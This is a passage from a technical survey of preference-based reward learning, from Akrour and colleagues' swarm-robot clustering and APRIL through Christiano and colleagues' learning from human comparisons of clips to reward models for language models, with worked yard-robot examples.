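A network can learn only from the information in its inputs. If they include the robot's position but no image of the ground, it can learn to avoid the flower bed's coordinates in one yard, but it can't recognise flowers in another. The architecture also adds assumptions. A network that looks at one cell at a time can't penalise noise near a bedroom window unless some input already measures the distance to the window. Using the same filter across a whole map assumes that identical patches of ground should have the same reward wherever they are.

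The loss used to learn the features also determines what they keep. Trampling a flower hardly changes how a robot moves, so a small set of forward dynamics features may leave flowers out. Autoencoder features are more likely to keep things that vary a lot between states, whether or not the expert cares about them. Jain and colleagues call the features in their main experiment task-agnostic, and the network learns them from the learner's own experience, not from the demonstration. They assume that features that can distinguish many kinds of behaviour can also express the expert's reward. Their results on ten tasks support this for running, walking, standing and jumping, where the reward depends mostly on how the body moves.

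Flexible features also increase the number of rewards that fit the same recordings. Suppose all the grass in the recorded yard is in the sun and all the paving is in the shade. A designer who lists only "grass" gets a reward that works in other yards. A network given both grass and sunlight as inputs might learn to avoid the sun, and no number of recordings from that yard would reveal the mistake. The expert would have to demonstrate the task in a yard with shaded grass or sunny paving, or someone would have to judge the robot's attempts there.

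## 2011 and 2012, features from the robot's own logs and rankings by a judge

When nobody can demonstrate a task, people can only judge the robot's attempts at it. *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) starts from such a case, swarm robotics, in which many small, cheap robots together accomplish something that none could do alone. The method replaces the expert's demonstrations with a judge's rankings, and the designer's features with features that the robot derives from its own sensor and motor logs.

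### Why nobody could demonstrate the task

A person can demonstrate driving, but can hardly demonstrate how to act as one robot in a swarm, with only a handful of short-range sensors and two motors. Even an expert who could do so would usually not know what the robot should do, because people know what the swarm as a whole should achieve but not how each member should act to achieve it. Akrour and colleagues compare the problem to designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony accomplishes a given task.

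Simulation doesn't help much either. The computation it needs grows faster than the number of robots, and cheap robots differ from one another because of manufacturing tolerances, so physical experiments give widely varying results that a simulator predicts poorly. Without a simulator, the designer also loses what Akrour and colleagues call informed features, such as a robot's distance from its target or from other robots, which a small robot can't measure. The designer can then only run policies on the robots and have a person watch and say which of two did better.

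Demonstrating a task to a swarm has since become easier. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, Kraus and Kuckling (2026) point out that most imitation learning for swarms takes its demonstrations from an existing policy. They call this a bootstrapping paradox, because a designer who already has the policy doesn't need to imitate it. Their own tool lets a person select robots on a screen, or place beacons in the arena, and assign simple behaviours such as "come", "leave" and "stop". A version of Ho and Ermon's adversarial method used 51-second demonstrations to learn six missions, including gathering, spreading out and foraging, and its policies performed about as well as the demonstrations. The policies also worked on three real robots. But Kraus and Kuckling chose basic missions to reduce the risk of failed demonstrations, and their discriminator relies on 23 hand-picked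 measurements of the swarm, such as the robots' average distance from its centre. *EgoSwarm* (2026) uses demonstrations by groups of people to train robots to hand over and carry objects together.

### Describing a run by its readings

In the 2011 experiments, a small neural network turned sensor readings into motor commands, so a policy was a list of 121 network weights. Those weights describe behaviour poorly, because two networks with similar weights can act very differently. Akrour and colleagues therefore describe a policy by what the robot senses and does while following it. They call this the behavioural representation.

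At each time step, the robot records all its sensor and motor values as one list of numbers, called a reading. It then processes the readings in order.

1. The first reading becomes the centre of the first cluster.
2. The robot compares each later reading with every centre found so far. The distance between two readings is the largest difference in any single sensor or motor value.
3. If the reading is farther than a chosen radius ε from every centre, it becomes the centre of a new cluster.
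4. At the end of the run, the robot calculates the share of readings that lie within ε of each centre:

μ[i] = (number of readings within ε of centre i) / (number of readings).

The list of shares, μ, describes the policy. Suppose the delivery robot in the yard has one proximity sensor and one motor. The sensor reads 0 when the way ahead is clear and 1 when it touches something, and the motor's speed runs from 0 to 1. The radius is 0.45, the value Akrour and colleagues used.

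| Time step | Proximity | Speed | Distance to nearest existing centre | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | – | 1 (new) |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2 (new) |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 (new) |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

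Five of the ten readings fall in cluster 1, two in cluster 2 and three in cluster 3, so μ = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Nobody had to choose the categories in advance, but a person can see from the centres that cluster 1 is fast driving in the open, cluster 2 is fast driving close to an obstacle, and cluster 3 is almost standing still in front of one.

The shares serve the same purpose as feature expectations in Abbeel and Ng's method, but Akrour and colleagues write that theirs come from trajectories "as opposed to being defined from prior knowledge". The clusters depend only on what the robot has sensed and done. Levine, Popović and Koltun also constructed features from data, but those features depended on the reward that their algorithm was fitting at the time.

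New clusters can appear at any time. Suppose a second policy leaves the robot idle in the open for most of its run. The reading (0.1, 0.0) is at least 0.8 from all three centres, so it starts cluster 4, and the second policy's shares are, say, (0.2, 0, 0, 0.8). The first policy's shares stay the same, with a zero added for cluster 4, so its list becomes (0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0) and can be compared with the second. The zero is exactly right in this example, but in general it is a convention, because a reading on the edge of an old cluster may also lie within ε of a centre that the robot finds later.

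### What the clusters can miss

A smaller ε separates readings more finely, but it also creates more clusters, and so more weights to estimate from the same few rankings. If the readings vary in b independent ways, halving ε multiplies the number of clusters by about 2ᵇ. That is a factor of 8 for b = 3 and 1,024 for b = 10, the total number of sensors and motors on the robot in the experiments. With ε = 0.45 the number of clusters stayed below 1,000, but Akrour and colleagues regard the exponential growth in clusters as the main limitation of their approach.

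A large radius merges different situations, and some situations look identical to the robot at any radius. The infrared sensors in the experiments had a range of 6 cm, in an arena of 6.4 square metres, so all places far from a wall looked alike. The sensors also hardly distinguished another robot from an obstacle. Starting positions add noise, since a robot that starts in a corner spends its first steps getting out. Akrour and colleagues suggest discarding the early part of each run.

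The clusters may not capture what the judge cares about. If the flowers are too low for the proximity sensor to detect, route B and route D, the one through the flower bed, can produce identical shares. A judge will rank B above D every time, and no weights on the clusters can reproduce that ranking. The judge's answers at least reveal this conflict, but a feature can still be missing, now because the robot's sensors don't detect it rather than because the designer left it off the list.

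The shares also discard the order of events. A robot that waits by the gate and then crosses the yard can have the same shares as one that crosses right away and then waits on the other side, although the difference would matter to a customer expecting a delivery.

Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, let a person influence the features directly. A neural network learns to compress images of a swarm's paths, and a person sorts some of the images into kinds of behaviour. Further training then places images of the same kind close together. For simulated robots with two sensors, a search with these features found 19% more kinds of behaviour than a search with five hand-made features from earlier work. The gain was only 3% for the single-sensor robots for which experts had designed those five features. The aim was to catalogue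 what a swarm can do. The method needs a view of the whole swarm from above, which the robots of 2011 did not have.

### Fitting a return to a ranking

The judge's rankings provide the weights. Akrour and colleagues assume that the return of a policy is linear in its shares, J(μ) = w · μ, and look for the smallest weights that reproduce the ranking with some room to spare:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C × (sum of the slacks ξᵢⱼ)

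subject to w · μᵢ − w · μⱼ ≥ 1 − ξᵢⱼ and ξᵢⱼ ≥ 0 whenever the judge ranks policy i above policy j.

This is a ranking support vector machine. It closely resembles maximum margin planning, with the judge's ranking in place of the expert's path. The slacks and C work the same way in both.

Suppose the judge in the yard prefers the first policy, with shares (0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0), to the second, which mostly stood idle, with shares (0.2, 0, 0, 0.8). With C = 1, the best weights are simply the difference between the two lists:

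w = (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, −0.8).

Idling in the open gets a large penalty, as it should. But standing in front of an obstacle gets a reward of 0.3, only because the better run happened to include some of it. Now the robot shows a third policy that drives in the open all the time, with shares (1, 0, 0, 0), and the judge ranks it above both of the others. The best weights become

w = (0.8, 0, 0, −0.8),

and the mistaken reward is gone. Akrour and colleagues describe this kind of change. A cluster may get a high weight early on because it separates mediocre policies from hopeless ones, and lose that weight once the judge has seen better policies. The weights therefore depend on which policies the judge has seen. Like the weights in Abbeel and Ng's method, they guide the search and are weak evidence of what the judge ultimately wants.

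Because μ is an average over time steps, w · μ is the average weight of the clusters that the robot passes through. The method therefore produces an ordinary reward for each time step, which the robot can compute on board from its own readings. Akrour and colleagues suggest that a robot could later use this reward to adjust its policy as its motors wear out. The return also doesn't depend on how the policy is represented, so a designer could replace the neural network with another kind of controller and keep the weights.

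### The loop

Preference-based policy learning repeats four steps.

1. The robot runs a policy while the judge watches, and stores its shares in an archive.
2. The judge places the new policy in the ranking of all the policies shown so far.
3. The ranking support vector machine fits new weights w to the whole ranking.
4. The robot searches on its own for a policy that scores well, and returns to step 1 with the best one it finds.

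The last step is the laborious one because no formula connects the 121 network weights to the shares, so the robot has to try policies out. In the experiments, it made seven random variations of its best network, ran each of them, calculated their shares and scores, and kept the best. It repeated this process before showing anything to the judge, for a total of ten rounds in the maze task and five in the two-robot task.

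The score can't be the return alone. A newly discovered cluster has a weight of zero, so under J there is nothing to gain from finding one, and a search guided only by J would stay among familiar situations. Akrour and colleagues therefore maximise

F(μ) = J(μ) + α × E(μ),

where E(μ) is the difference between the candidate and the most similar policy in the archive. To compare two policies, count the clusters that only the first visits (a), those that only the second visits (b), and those that both visit (c). The difference is

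(a + b − c) / √((a + c)(b + c)).

It equals −1 if both policies visit exactly the same clusters. If each visits three clusters, it is 0 when they share two of them and 2 when they share none. The factor α increases when the judge prefers a policy to its predecessors and decreases otherwise, so the robot explores more while it is making progress.

Random networks mostly produce dull behavior that is hard to rank, so the method chooses its starting policies from a random batch. It picks the policy that spreads its time most evenly over many clusters, and then the one that differs most from it. In the experiments, this selection made little difference after the first few rankings.

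Akrour and colleagues prove that the method converges on a toy problem, a row of N cells in which the robot should get as far to the right as it can. Each new candidate has a probability of at least 1/(eN), or about 1 in 27 for ten cells, of going exactly one cell farther than the best policy so far. If α is small enough, the score ranks such a candidate above every policy that goes less far. The proof relies on a judge who never makes mistakes and on a representation that records precisely how far the robot got, so it does not cover judges who care about something the clusters leave out.

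### A maze, two robots and a small grid

The method is meant for robots without a simulator, but Akrour and colleagues tested it in simulation so that others could reproduce the results. The judge was also simulated. In the maze task, for example, a program ranked higher the policy that came closer to the target or reached it earlier, and scored a tie when the difference was less than 50 units of distance or 50 time steps. All results are averages over 41 runs.

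They compared the method with two simpler searches. One had no learned return and relied on the judge to assess every candidate. The other, novelty search, does not use the judge and searches for behaviour unlike anything in its archive.

In the maze, the robot had 2,000 time steps to get from one end to the other, about twice as many as an ideal controller needs. With preference-based policy learning, it reached the target after showing the judge 39 policies on average. The search without a learned return needed 140. Novelty search did worse than either.

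The method saves the judge's time but uses more robot time. At seven variations in each of ten rounds, the robot makes 70 runs between showings, or roughly 2,600 runs by the time the judge has seen 39 policies. The search without a learned return presumably needed only 140 runs. Thousands of extra runs take little time in a simulator, but they would take a long time on the physical robots for which Akrour and colleagues designed the method. The judge also does slightly more work than the figure of 39 suggests, because placing a new policy in a ranked list of 38 can take six pairwise comparisons, even if the judge starts in the middle and halves the list each time.

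The maze results also depended heavily on the representation. When Akrour and colleagues ran the same method with the return as a weighted sum of the 121 network weights instead of the shares, it learned very little and was no faster than asking the judge about everything. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) explain why in *APRIL*. The judge responds to behaviour, which can change abruptly with the network's weights, and a weighted sum of those weights cannot represent such jumps. For example, a tiny change in the weights can make the robot turn right instead of left at an obstacle, after which the rest of the run is different.

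In the second task, the closest the experiments came to a swarm, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena together. The simulated judge counted the tiles that either robot visited while the two were close to each other. Under most policies, the robots wandered apart and scored almost nothing. The learned return reduced the number of questions to the judge about tenfold. Novelty search did slightly but significantly worse than asking the judge about every candidate.

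The smallest problem was a four-by-four grid in which the robot had to reach the opposite corner and stay there. Novelty search found an optimal policy at its 20th attempt, and preference-based policy learning at about its 30th. There are 4¹⁶ policies, about 4.3 billion, but the shares distinguish only 6,334 kinds of behaviour, so trying something different each time soon finds an optimal one. Novelty search then tried other behaviours, because reaching the goal a second time was no longer novel. In 100 attempts it found two optimal policies, against about 25 for preference-based policy learning.

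A program applies the same rule to every pair, whereas a person can get tired or distracted, so these experiments can't show how well the method works with a person. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag ranked a real robot's runs themselves and made mistakes. Researchers who train swarms from comparisons still use artificial judges. *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm* (2025), on fleets of unmanned boats, takes its comparisons from a language model and imitates human error by corrupting up to 10% of them at random.

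### APRIL, or choosing what to show next

The judge's patience is limited, so it matters which policy the robot shows next. The exploration term of 2011 was a rule of thumb that favoured anything different. APRIL, short for active preference-learning based reinforcement learning, chooses the next policy by estimating how much the judge's answer is likely to help. The judge's task is also simpler, because the judge only has to say whether the new trajectory is better than the best one so far.

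Many weight vectors are consistent with the answers that the judge has given. Under each of them, the robot will end up with whichever is better, the new trajectory u or the current best u*. The expected utility of selection averages this over all the consistent weight vectors:

EUS(u) = average over w of max(w · u, w · u*).

Suppose only two weight vectors are left, both equally likely, and the current best trajectory has a return of 1.0 under each.

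| Candidate | Return under first w | Return under second w | Average return | Expected utility of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Risky | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The safe candidate has the higher average return, but the robot should show the risky one. If the judge likes it, the robot gains a lot. If the judge doesn't, the robot keeps its current best and can use the judge's answer to identify the right weight vector. Showing the safe candidate would improve the return slightly but wouldn't help distinguish the two weight vectors, because both predict the same answer.

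With hundreds of clusters, averaging over all the consistent weight vectors is infeasible, so APRIL makes two approximations. It divides the weight vectors into those that favour u and those that favour u*, and represents each group by a single vector, found by refitting the ranking support vector machine with that answer added. It then estimates each group's probability from how easily the support vector machine could fit the answer. In an artificial test with 1,000 candidates, this method chose about as well as an estimate based on 10,000 sampled weight vectors. The approximation got worse as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100, and its advantage over random choice began to shrink. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge that their version lacks the guarantees of the exact criterion. They also assume that the judge's answers never contradict each other, reasoning that there are always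 far fewer answers than clusters.

### APRIL and inverse reinforcement learning

Akrour and colleagues see their approach as a relative of Abbeel and Ng's, since both alternate between estimating a return and finding a policy for it. They state three differences:

- Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an expert's trajectory, which by assumption is better than anything the learner has produced. Their approach receives one bit of information at a time, namely whether the latest trajectory is better than the previous best.
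- Inverse reinforcement learning solves a whole reinforcement learning problem in every round, with a model of the environment. Their approach searches directly among policies by trying them.
- Inverse reinforcement learning gets informed features from a designer. Their approach uses clusters of the robot's own readings.

They compared the two on two standard test problems, averaging over 101 runs and again simulating the judge. The first is a model of cancer treatment. Each month the policy chooses a drug dose between 0 and 1. The drug shrinks the tumour but makes the patient sicker. The patient starts with a tumour of size 1.3 and a toxicity of 0. A full dose in the first month reduces the tumour to 0.7 and raises the toxicity to 0.73, before random variation. The simulated judge preferred the trajectory with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months. In the second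 problem, mountain car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The judge preferred the trajectory that reached the top sooner or came closer to it.

| | Inverse reinforcement learning | APRIL |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | 2 rounds | About 15 rounds |
| Mountain car | 7 rounds on average | About 15 rounds |

A general-purpose optimiser called CMA-ES, which they ran with default settings, never caught up on either problem.

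A round means something different in each column, so these figures do not show that inverse reinforcement learning is the better method. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a complete trajectory from an expert who already knows how to solve the problem, then refines its weights by computation without asking the expert anything more. In APRIL, each round is one yes-or-no question. Fifteen answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possibilities, and a single mountain car trajectory that reaches the top contains far more information than that about how to get there. The comparison does show that learning without an expert took only about fifteen questions on these two problems. Inverse reinforcement learning would have no results to report for a swarm, because no expert trajectory exists.

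The results for inverse reinforcement learning also depended on the features. Akrour and colleagues suggest that the cancer problem was easy because the expert's trajectory spends much of its time with no tumour and no toxicity. The cluster for that state gets the highest weight at once, and the learner heads for it. A mountain car run stops as soon as the car reaches the top, so the goal never appears among the recorded readings, and the task can only be expressed by penalising every other cluster. They attribute the slower result on mountain car to the lack of expert features, which suggests that they gave inverse reinforcement learning the same clusters as APRIL. A hand-designed feature such as height above the valley floor would probably have helped.

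### Ranking actions instead of policies

Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) presented a different way to combine comparisons with reinforcement learning, at the same conference where preference-based policy learning appeared. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, their basic judgement is that in state s, taking action a and then following the current policy is better than taking action b and then following it.

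The algorithm improves a policy step by step.

1. It picks a sample of states. In each one it simulates every available action several times, following the current policy afterwards.
2. For every pair of actions whose results differ significantly, it records which was better.
3. It trains one classifier for each pair of actions. In a new state, the classifiers vote, and the votes put all the actions in order.
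4. The policy that always takes the top-ranked action becomes the new current policy.

An earlier algorithm, approximate policy iteration, learned from a state only if one action beat all the others there. It discarded any state where two actions tied for best, even if both were clearly better than the rest. Cheng and colleagues tested both algorithms on mountain car and on balancing a pole, with 3, 5, 9 and 17 possible actions. The earlier algorithm succeeded less often as the number of actions grew, because states with a single best action became rare. The success rate of the ranking algorithm hardly changed. Comparing all the actions in a state also produced more comparisons per simulation than comparing just two, since simulating five actions can yield ten comparisons, while simulating two can yield only one.

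Their other test used the cancer model, with four fixed doses and a period of six months. Earlier researchers had given a patient's death a reward of −60 and chosen several other scores and thresholds that strongly influenced the results. Cheng and colleagues consider that number arbitrary and avoid it by comparing treatments on each criterion separately. A treatment is better if the patient survives only under it. If the patient survives under both, the better treatment must be at least as good on both tumour size and toxicity. Otherwise the two are incomparable, and the algorithm learns nothing from the pair. Akrour and colleagues' simulated judge, in contrast, added tumour size to toxicity, giving them equal weight.

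On 200 simulated patients, no random mixture of the four constant doses could match the learned policy on both criteria at once. In a longer version of the same work, *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012) report that the learned policy also led to fewer deaths than the other policies, a statistically significant difference.

This approach would not have helped with swarms, because it needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state and try each action there. The comparisons in its experiments also came from that simulator, not from a person. It has an advantage when the judge is an expert who can assess single decisions. A ranking of whole policies doesn't show which moment the judge disliked, as Akrour and colleagues recognise in both of their papers. Comparing actions locates the mistake exactly, but the judge has to foresee what each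 action will lead to.

Annotated chess games contain both kinds of judgement. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that annotators mark individual moves as good or bad, and positions as better for White or Black. An annotator who marks a move is judging an action, and one who marks a position is in effect judging the trajectory that led to it. The two judgements can disagree, since a brilliant move may be the only one that avoids immediate defeat and still leave its player in a poor position, and a player who overlooks a checkmate may still be winning. In 2012, Fürnkranz and colleagues were still working out how to learn from such annotations, because their algorithm generates new comparisons as it runs and the annotators had judged only games that people had already played.

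## From 2012, learning rewards from comparisons

A system that learns from a judge's comparisons instead of an expert's demonstrations still needs a source of features. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag's robots built features from their own sensor logs. Other researchers fitted weights to features that a designer had chosen, as Abbeel and Ng had done with demonstrations. From 2017, neural networks learned features from the comparisons.

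### Comparisons with features chosen in advance

Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli published *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* in 2012. They assume that the judge has a target policy in mind and the reward is the distance to that policy. The target is a linear function of hand-coded features, and Bayesian inference updates the probability of each possible target as the judge answers queries. The robot then follows the most probable target policy, so the method needs no reinforcement learning.

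In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) adopted much of Wilson and colleagues' way of asking questions but doubted that the rest of the method would extend to complex tasks or to real people. Wilson and colleagues generated their judge's answers from the same Bayesian model that the learner used to interpret them. Their method also assumes that the robot can start from any sensible state, which is easy in a yard. A walking robot has dozens of joint angles and speeds and could never reach most random combinations of them.

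Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, return to the weighted sum of features. If the judge prefers trajectory i to trajectory j, the weights should satisfy

w · (f(i) − f(j)) > 0.

This applies Ng and Russell's idea, that the expert's policy should have a higher value than any other, to two recorded trajectories. A policy's feature expectations depend on how the environment responds to its actions, but the method only has to add up the features of each recorded trajectory, so it needs no model of the environment.

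Many sets of weights usually satisfy all the comparisons, so Wirth and colleagues tried two ways of choosing among them. The Bayesian version scores weights mostly by how many comparisons they satisfy, with a small bonus for wide margins. With ten comparisons, each one satisfied multiplies the weights' probability by a factor between 0.95 and 1, and each one contradicted multiplies it by at most 0.05, so no margin can make up for an extra contradiction.

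The other version is a linear program adapted from Ng and Russell. It keeps every weight between −1 and 1 and maximises the sum of the margins, counting negative margins twice. Suppose that, in the yard, the judge prefers route B to both A and C. The margins are 3p − 2q and 2q − p. Their sum is 2p, so the program sets the step penalty p to its limit of 1. Any grass penalty q from 0.5 to 1 then gives the same total, so the choice of q within that range is arbitrary.

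This method builds its features by a fixed procedure. On small grids, each state gets its own feature. In continuous tasks, the algorithm picks some of the states and actions the robot has visited and centres a feature on each, with a value that falls with distance from the centre. The pendulum swing-up task used 700 such features. The designer doesn't have to decide which situations matter, but still has to choose the measurements and how quickly a feature's value falls.

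In each round, the robot produced ten trajectories and a simulated judge answered one question, preferring the trajectory with the higher true reward. On the acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing its tip above a line, the linear program reached a median score of −211 after 15 rounds, compared with −385 for an earlier preference method. Because random behaviour rarely reaches the goal, Wirth and colleagues had made sure that every run produced a usable comparison within three rounds. The linear program did well on all four of their tasks and took less than a tenth of a second to solve, while the Bayesian sampler took between 80 and 150 seconds. The sampler's main advantage is that it can allow for a judge's mistakes, but they did not test this because their judge made none.

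### Choosing the question that rules out most

APRIL chose which of the robot's policies to show the judge next. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), a computer instead constructs two driving trajectories and shows them to a person. The reward is a weighted sum of features.

Each list of weights is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. An answer that B is better than A means that w · (f(B) − f(A)) is positive. The points where this product is zero form a flat surface through the origin, at right angles to f(B) − f(A). This surface cuts the space in two, and the answer indicates which side the true weights are on.

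People make mistakes, so an answer lowers the probability of weights inconsistent with it but doesn't rule them out. The Stanford AI Lab explains this as Bayes' rule again, with an answer in place of an expert's action.

In her doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) uses a log-concave distribution, one whose logarithm never curves upwards. Such a distribution has no separate peaks, which makes it easier to sample from.

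Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the method chooses one question at a time, picking the one whose answer should remove the most volume, meaning the most probability from the space of weights. In the yard, suppose a step has a penalty of 1 and a grass cell has a penalty between 0 and 2, with all values equally likely. For simplicity, assume the judge makes no mistakes.

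| Question | The answer depends on whether | Range removed by each answer | Average removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C? | q is above 1 | 50% or 50% | 50% |
| A or B? | q is above 1.5 | 25% or 75% | 37.5% |
| B or C? | q is above 0.5 | 25% or 75% | 37.5% |

The method has the judge compare A and C. If the judge prefers C, q must be below 1, and the next comparison is between B and C, which halves the range again. If the judge then prefers B, q is between 0.5 and 1. No further comparison of these three routes can narrow the range, but the method can also use routes the robot hasn't taken. For example, in a yard where the way round takes seven steps instead of eight, avoiding four grass cells takes three extra steps, so the judge's choice depends on whether q is above 0.75.

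Sadigh and colleagues prove a bound on the number of rounds needed to converge. In their driving simulator, the method approached the desired reward faster than versions that ignored the volume removed when choosing questions or did not construct their own trajectories. In a study with people, the method learned similar weights for different participants. They may all want much the same from a car, or the features may have been too coarse to capture differences in their tastes.

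*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) replaces volume removal, which has a flaw when judges are uncertain. Let P be the chance that the judge picks the first option, averaged over all the weights that are still plausible. The average volume removed is

1 − P² − (1 − P)²,

which is largest when P is one half. Showing the judge the same trajectory twice achieves exactly that. The formula can't distinguish a question that the robot can't predict from one that the person can't answer.

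Information gain does distinguish them. It is the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the weights. Suppose two weight vectors are equally likely, and a question makes the judge pick the first option 95% of the time under one and 5% of the time under the other. P is then one half, and the information gain is about 0.71 bits. For a question that compares two identical trajectories, P is also one half, but the gain is zero. A question with a high gain is therefore usually easy for the person to answer. In experiments with a Fetch robot, which has a single arm on a wheeled base, users reported that these questions were easier, and in simulation the robot learned faster than with volume removal.

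Asking better questions can't make up for a missing feature. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) fit comparisons with a Gaussian process instead of a weighted sum, as Levine and colleagues had done for demonstrations. A Gaussian process can represent curved relationships between the features and the reward, such as speed being comfortable only up to a point, but it can't supply a missing feature either.

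### A neural network that scores short clips

Christiano and colleagues scored behaviour entirely with a neural network r, which maps an observation and an action to a reward. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they can't be compared. The method discards pairs that the person can't compare.

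The network predicts the answer with the Bradley-Terry model, using the sum of the rewards in each clip as its score. (Later research questions whether people judge clips by their total reward.) Write P for the predicted chance that the person prefers clip 1. Training minimises

loss = −Σ [ μ₁ log P + μ₂ log(1 − P) ],

where μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0 if the person preferred clip 1, the reverse if they preferred clip 2, and both are one half for a tie. If clip 1 scores one point more than clip 2, then P is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the person agrees and 1.31 if they don't.

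The derivative shows how comparisons shape the features. When the person prefers clip 1, each training step changes the network's parameters θ in proportion to

(1 − P) × ( Σ ∂r/∂θ over clip 1 − Σ ∂r/∂θ over clip 2 ).

For a linear reward, the bracket is the difference in feature counts. If p and q are both 1 and the judge prefers B to A, the weights change in proportion to 0.27 × (−3, 2), which raises the penalty for steps and lowers the penalty for grass. If the reward is a network, the judge's answer also changes the features, as each update did in Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner's method.

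Three processes run side by side:

1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves its policy using the network's current rewards.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and sends them to a person.
3. The network trains on all the comparisons so far and passes its new rewards to the agent.

Christiano and colleagues make several adjustments so that the loop works in practice. They train three networks on different random samples of the comparisons and average their normalised rewards. They draw ten times as many candidate pairs as they need and show people those on which the networks' predictions differ most. They also assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which limits the loss from any one answer to −log 0.05, or about 3. Without that assumption, a single mistake on an obvious pair could produce an enormous loss.

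They also changed the simulators so that runs no longer ended when a robot fell over or a player lost a life, because an agent can learn something about the task from when its runs end, without any comparisons. Normalising the rewards to an average of zero deals with a related problem, which is that adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change any prediction about two clips of equal length.

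### Backflips, Atari and the need to keep asking

Contractors read one or two sentences about each task, then compared pairs of clips, spending an average of three to five seconds on each pair. Christiano and colleagues also tested simulated judges that always chose the clip with more true reward. For the new behaviours, the researchers made the comparisons themselves.

| Task | Human comparisons | Outcome |
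|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 700 per task | Usually slightly worse than with a simulated judge |
| Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games |
| Hopping robot, backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running robot, one leg | 800 | Moves forward while standing on one leg |
| Enduro, keeping level with other cars | About 1,300 | Keeps level for much of the run |

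On the robot tasks, training on 700 simulated answers worked nearly as well as training on the true reward, and training on 1,400 worked slightly better than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave the agent earlier credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. On Ant, a four-legged robot, training on human answers worked better than training on simulated ones, apparently because the human judges were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

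Atari games were harder. With simulated answers, the method matched or approached ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, learned more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout. Training on human answers often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated ones. With human judges, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, the agent did better with human judges than with the true reward, because the judges gave credit for approaching another car as well as for passing it, and an agent exploring at random rarely passes one. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences between human and simulated judges mean little.

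Compared with APRIL, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons but used less than ten times as much human time, because their judges watched clips instead of whole runs. Using single frames instead of clips did not save effort, because people needed a while to understand any situation and the network needed many more comparisons of frames to learn as much. Choosing questions by disagreement helped less reliably, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing at random.

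The most instructive failure came from collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The agent's behaviour changes as it learns, so a reward network trained only on early behaviour has to score situations that nobody has judged. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. New comparisons correct such a reward because they include the odd behaviour it has produced. The evidence for this remedy is empirical. One of the paper's reviewers for NeurIPS (2017), a leading machine learning conference, recommended acceptance but noted that the paper offered little theory and no guarantees.

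### The linear layer at the end of a reward model

The last layer of such a network usually takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it. If we call those numbers φ(s), the reward is again w · φ(s), but training has chosen φ as well as w. Abbeel and Ng's identity therefore still holds for the finished network. But φ may have thousands of entries, and a person reading them will seldom find one that means "grass".

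Reward models for language models commonly have this form. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI took a trained language model and replaced the layer that turns its internal numbers into next-word predictions with one that outputs a single score for a prompt and an answer. People ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 comparisons, and the loss had the same form as Christiano and colleagues'. Most of the features come from the model's earlier training on text, and the comparisons adjust them and set the final weights.

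Because people compare answers to the same prompt, any part of the score that depends only on the prompt cancels out. A reward model can therefore rank two answers to one prompt even if its scores can't be compared across prompts. In 2026, developers still train language models on people's comparisons, but they also use judgements by other models and, for mathematics and code, programs that check whether an answer is correct.

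### Features that predict the answers for the wrong reason

A network can predict a judge's answers from something the judge doesn't care about. Jeremy Tien, Jerry He and colleagues studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), using simulated tasks whose true reward they knew. They trained a reward network on comparisons and measured how well it predicted comparisons it had not seen. They then trained a policy on the learned reward and scored that policy by the true reward.

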